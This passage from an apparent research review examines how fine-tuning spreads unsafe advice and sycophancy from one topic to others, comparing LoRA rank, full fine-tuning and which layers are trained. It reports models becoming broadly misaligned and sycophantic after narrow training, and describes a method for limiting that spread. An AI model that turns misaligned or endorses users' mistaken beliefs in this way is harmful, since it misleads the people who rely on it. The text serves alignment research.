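Here α is the line's intercept and β is its slope. This α is not LoRA's scaling constant. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would become infinite, so if k of n answers show the trait, the rate is calculated as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1).

Suppose α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. A model that shows the trait 84% of the time in the training domain has a predicted value of −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1 elsewhere, or a rate of about 54%. A model that shows it 50% of the time in the training domain has a predicted value of −0.5 elsewhere, or a rate of about 31%.

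*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives a simple reason to expect a line, using image classifiers. Suppose each classifier has one level of skill, s, and labels an image of difficulty t correctly with probability Φ(s − t). If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ[(s − μ)/√(1 + σ²)].

On the probit scale, accuracy on any such test set rises linearly with s, so accuracies on two test sets also fall on a line when plotted against each other. The same holds for a trait if s is how strongly the model has it and t is how hard it is to elicit with a given question. The slope and intercept then depend only on the two sets of questions. LoRA and full fine-tuning would share a line if each only strengthened one tendency that affects both topics.

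Real models can depart from such a line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that a classifier that switches at random between a good model and guessing will do so. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found curved relations in datasets with misleading cues, even on the probit scale.

### Rank hardly changes the slope

For all ten unsafe pairs, and for the four sycophancy pairs with law as the training topic, a single line fit to the results of all five models had an R² of at least 0.9. In Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice, the slopes for different LoRA ranks and for full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13 on any of the five test topics. Changing the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, also changed the slope by at most 0.13. These settings reduced spread mainly by making the model learn less.

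The table shows the effect of such differences with the intercept fixed at −0.5. It compares a slope of 0.60 with one that is 0.13 higher and one that is 0.28 lower. The 0.28 is the median reduction from training only the last three layers.

| Rate in training domain | Elsewhere, slope 0.60 | Elsewhere, slope 0.73 | Elsewhere, slope 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 11% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
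| 84% | 54% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 69% | 76% | 51% |

A slope difference of 0.13 changes the predicted rate by at most 7 points in these rows. But lines with equal slopes can have different intercepts, so the slopes alone don't prove that the two methods spread a trait equally. The comparison also covers only unsafe advice, with one model and one training topic.

Work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait, gives another reason to doubt that rank matters much. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites a follow-up study in which an earlier pattern disappeared once the researchers tuned the learning rate for each LoRA rank and used enough data.

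### Predicting a new model

A line can fit the models used to draw it and still predict a new one badly. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four, and predicted the missing model's rates on other topics. They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared deviations from the mean).

A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means predicting the left-out model's own average would have been more accurate. The median score was 0.67 for unsafe behavior and 0.94 for sycophancy. Seven of the 50 scores for unsafe behavior were negative, and none of the 40 for sycophancy were.

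The typical error, converted back to percentages, was about 10 points for both traits, so the lower R² for unsafe behavior may partly reflect a narrower range of rates to predict. An error of that size is too large for a developer to rely on the prediction instead of testing a new model on other topics.

OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception to the shared pattern. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Predicting its cooking advice from the other models gave an R² of −6.81. So the slope can depend on the model as well as on the questions, contrary to the simple theory.

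### Training only the last layers

Which layers were trained mattered more than the rank of the update. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. In every unsafe pair, training only the last three of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers gave a lower slope than training all 48, with a median reduction of 0.28. Across the five models, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons.

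Training only early layers can make a trait spread further than training the whole model. When OLMo-3-7B was trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 with only the first three layers trained, 0.82 with all layers trained and 0.69 with only the last three trained. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* reports a similar effect in subliminal learning. LoRA on the first 14 of 28 layers passed on an animal preference more strongly than LoRA on all 28, for five animals and at both ranks tested.

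A lower slope doesn't always mean less spread. In the illustrative table, the shallowest line predicts the most spread when the rate in the training domain is 16%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared 302 pairs of actual runs. In each pair, one run had trained the first three layers and the other the last three, and their rates in the training domain were within 2 points of each other.

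Across 1,450 comparisons on other topics, the last-layer run had the lower rate 63% of the time, but the median difference was only about 2 points. In the 376 comparisons where both runs showed the trait at least half the time in the training domain, the last-layer run had the lower rate 94% of the time, by a median of 28 points. Training late layers therefore limits spread mainly when a model has learned the trait well. The 28-point difference probably overstates the benefit over ordinary training, because the comparison is with training the first three layers, which can spread a trait unusually far.

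Training later layers can also limit the spread of useful skills, which a developer may want to carry over to new material. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on passages from other sources and in other languages. The slope again fell as the trained layers moved later.

Nobody yet knows why depth has this effect. An unsafe steering vector produced the most unsafe answers when added to the activations of the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where a trait is easiest to trigger therefore do not reliably predict where training will make it spread.

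*BLOCK-EM* (2026) also limits spread, by identifying a small set of internal features that control misaligned behavior and discouraging training from strengthening them. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data, without harming performance on the trained task. The misalignment returned when training went on long enough, apparently through other features or layers. Mukherjee and colleagues trained for at most three passes through the data, so the benefit of late placement might also fade with longer training.

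### Why sycophancy spreads so easily

Sycophancy spread almost completely from one subject to another, whether fine-tuning updated the first three layers, the last three or the whole model. In each case, the rates of sycophancy in the two subjects were close to equal, so a model that agreed with 80% of mistaken beliefs about law would agree with roughly 80% of those about finance.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily than unsafe advice. The tests may also have been very close to the training data. In the paper's legal and medical examples, the user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, and the model endorses it. If the examples on other topics have the same form, the model faces nearly the same task each time, with a different subject. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, changing the subject did little to stop misalignment from spreading. However,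 in the warmth study, sycophancy rose after training on friendly replies to ordinary conversations, so it doesn't require training examples of this kind.

A model can become sycophantic on every topic without becoming harmful in other ways. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) trained models on sycophantic answers and then measured truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, deception and answers to open-ended questions. Misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points on every measure.

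### Reconciling this with the insecure-code result

Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code caused broad misalignment under LoRA (3.4% of answers) but hardly any under full fine-tuning (0.3%). This seems to contradict the finding that rank matters little, but both results can be true because the studies used different data, models and tests.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably their training data. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe advice and tested whether they gave unsafe advice on other topics, so the task stayed the same. Drake and Eberstadt trained on code but tested on conversation. When they trained on bad medical advice instead, both low-rank and full-parameter fine-tuning made their model broadly misaligned, so the two studies largely agree on the kind of data they share. Model size and the choice of test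 can't by themselves explain why the studies' results differ, because Drake and Eberstadt kept both the same for code and medical advice.

Model size may still matter in combination with the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters. In Drake and Eberstadt's smaller models, insecure code caused little misalignment at any LoRA rank, so at those sizes there may be almost no spread for the update method to affect.

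The tests also produce very different rates. Domingues and colleagues note that most studies of emergent misalignment use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, so the choice of questions can affect the rate. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs in two ways. They labelled 25.4% of the answers unsafe using their own instructions, written for each topic, but only 4.3% misaligned using the scoring method from the original insecure-code research, which Drake and Eberstadt also used. The fitted slopes were similar under both methods, so the scoring probably doesn't hide a large effect of rank, but the raw rates from the two studies aren't comparable.

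### Rank or training strength

It is unclear whether the gap on insecure code comes from rank or from training strength. On the probit scale, 3.4% and 0.3% are about 0.92 apart. If training strength alone explained this gap, with both methods following one line with a slope of 0.6, their rates of writing insecure code in the training domain would have to differ by 0.92/0.6 ≈ 1.5 on the same scale, which is as large as the gap between 94% and 50%.

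In two of Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA runs, the spread seems to depend on rank instead. With the same learning rate, adapters of ranks 1 and 64 wrote insecure code almost equally often (10.3% and 10.2% of their coherent code), but the share of misaligned prose answers was about five times as high at rank 1. These are single runs, though, and the rate of insecure code is a poor measure of how well a model has learned the trait, so models with equal rates may not have learned it equally well. At the end of full fine-tuning, the rate was 9.7% even for the model trained on secure code, compared with 10.8% for the model trained on insecure code.

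An experiment that combined the two studies could settle the question:

1. Train Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with several LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning. Use a range of learning rates and several seeds for each, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Measure how well each checkpoint has learned the trait, using new programming requests and a test that clearly separates models trained on insecure code from models trained on secure code.
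3. Measure misalignment outside programming with thousands of answers per checkpoint. With only 800, a change from no misaligned answers to one moves the result by about a third of a unit on the probit scale.
4. Plot the two rates against each other on probit axes, with a separate line for each rank and for full fine-tuning.

If all the checkpoints fall on one line, training strength explains the gap. If lower ranks show more misalignment at the same level of learning, rank has its own effect. If full fine-tuning lies well away from even the highest-rank adapters, the cause may be another feature of LoRA, such as the way it multiplies two trained matrices.
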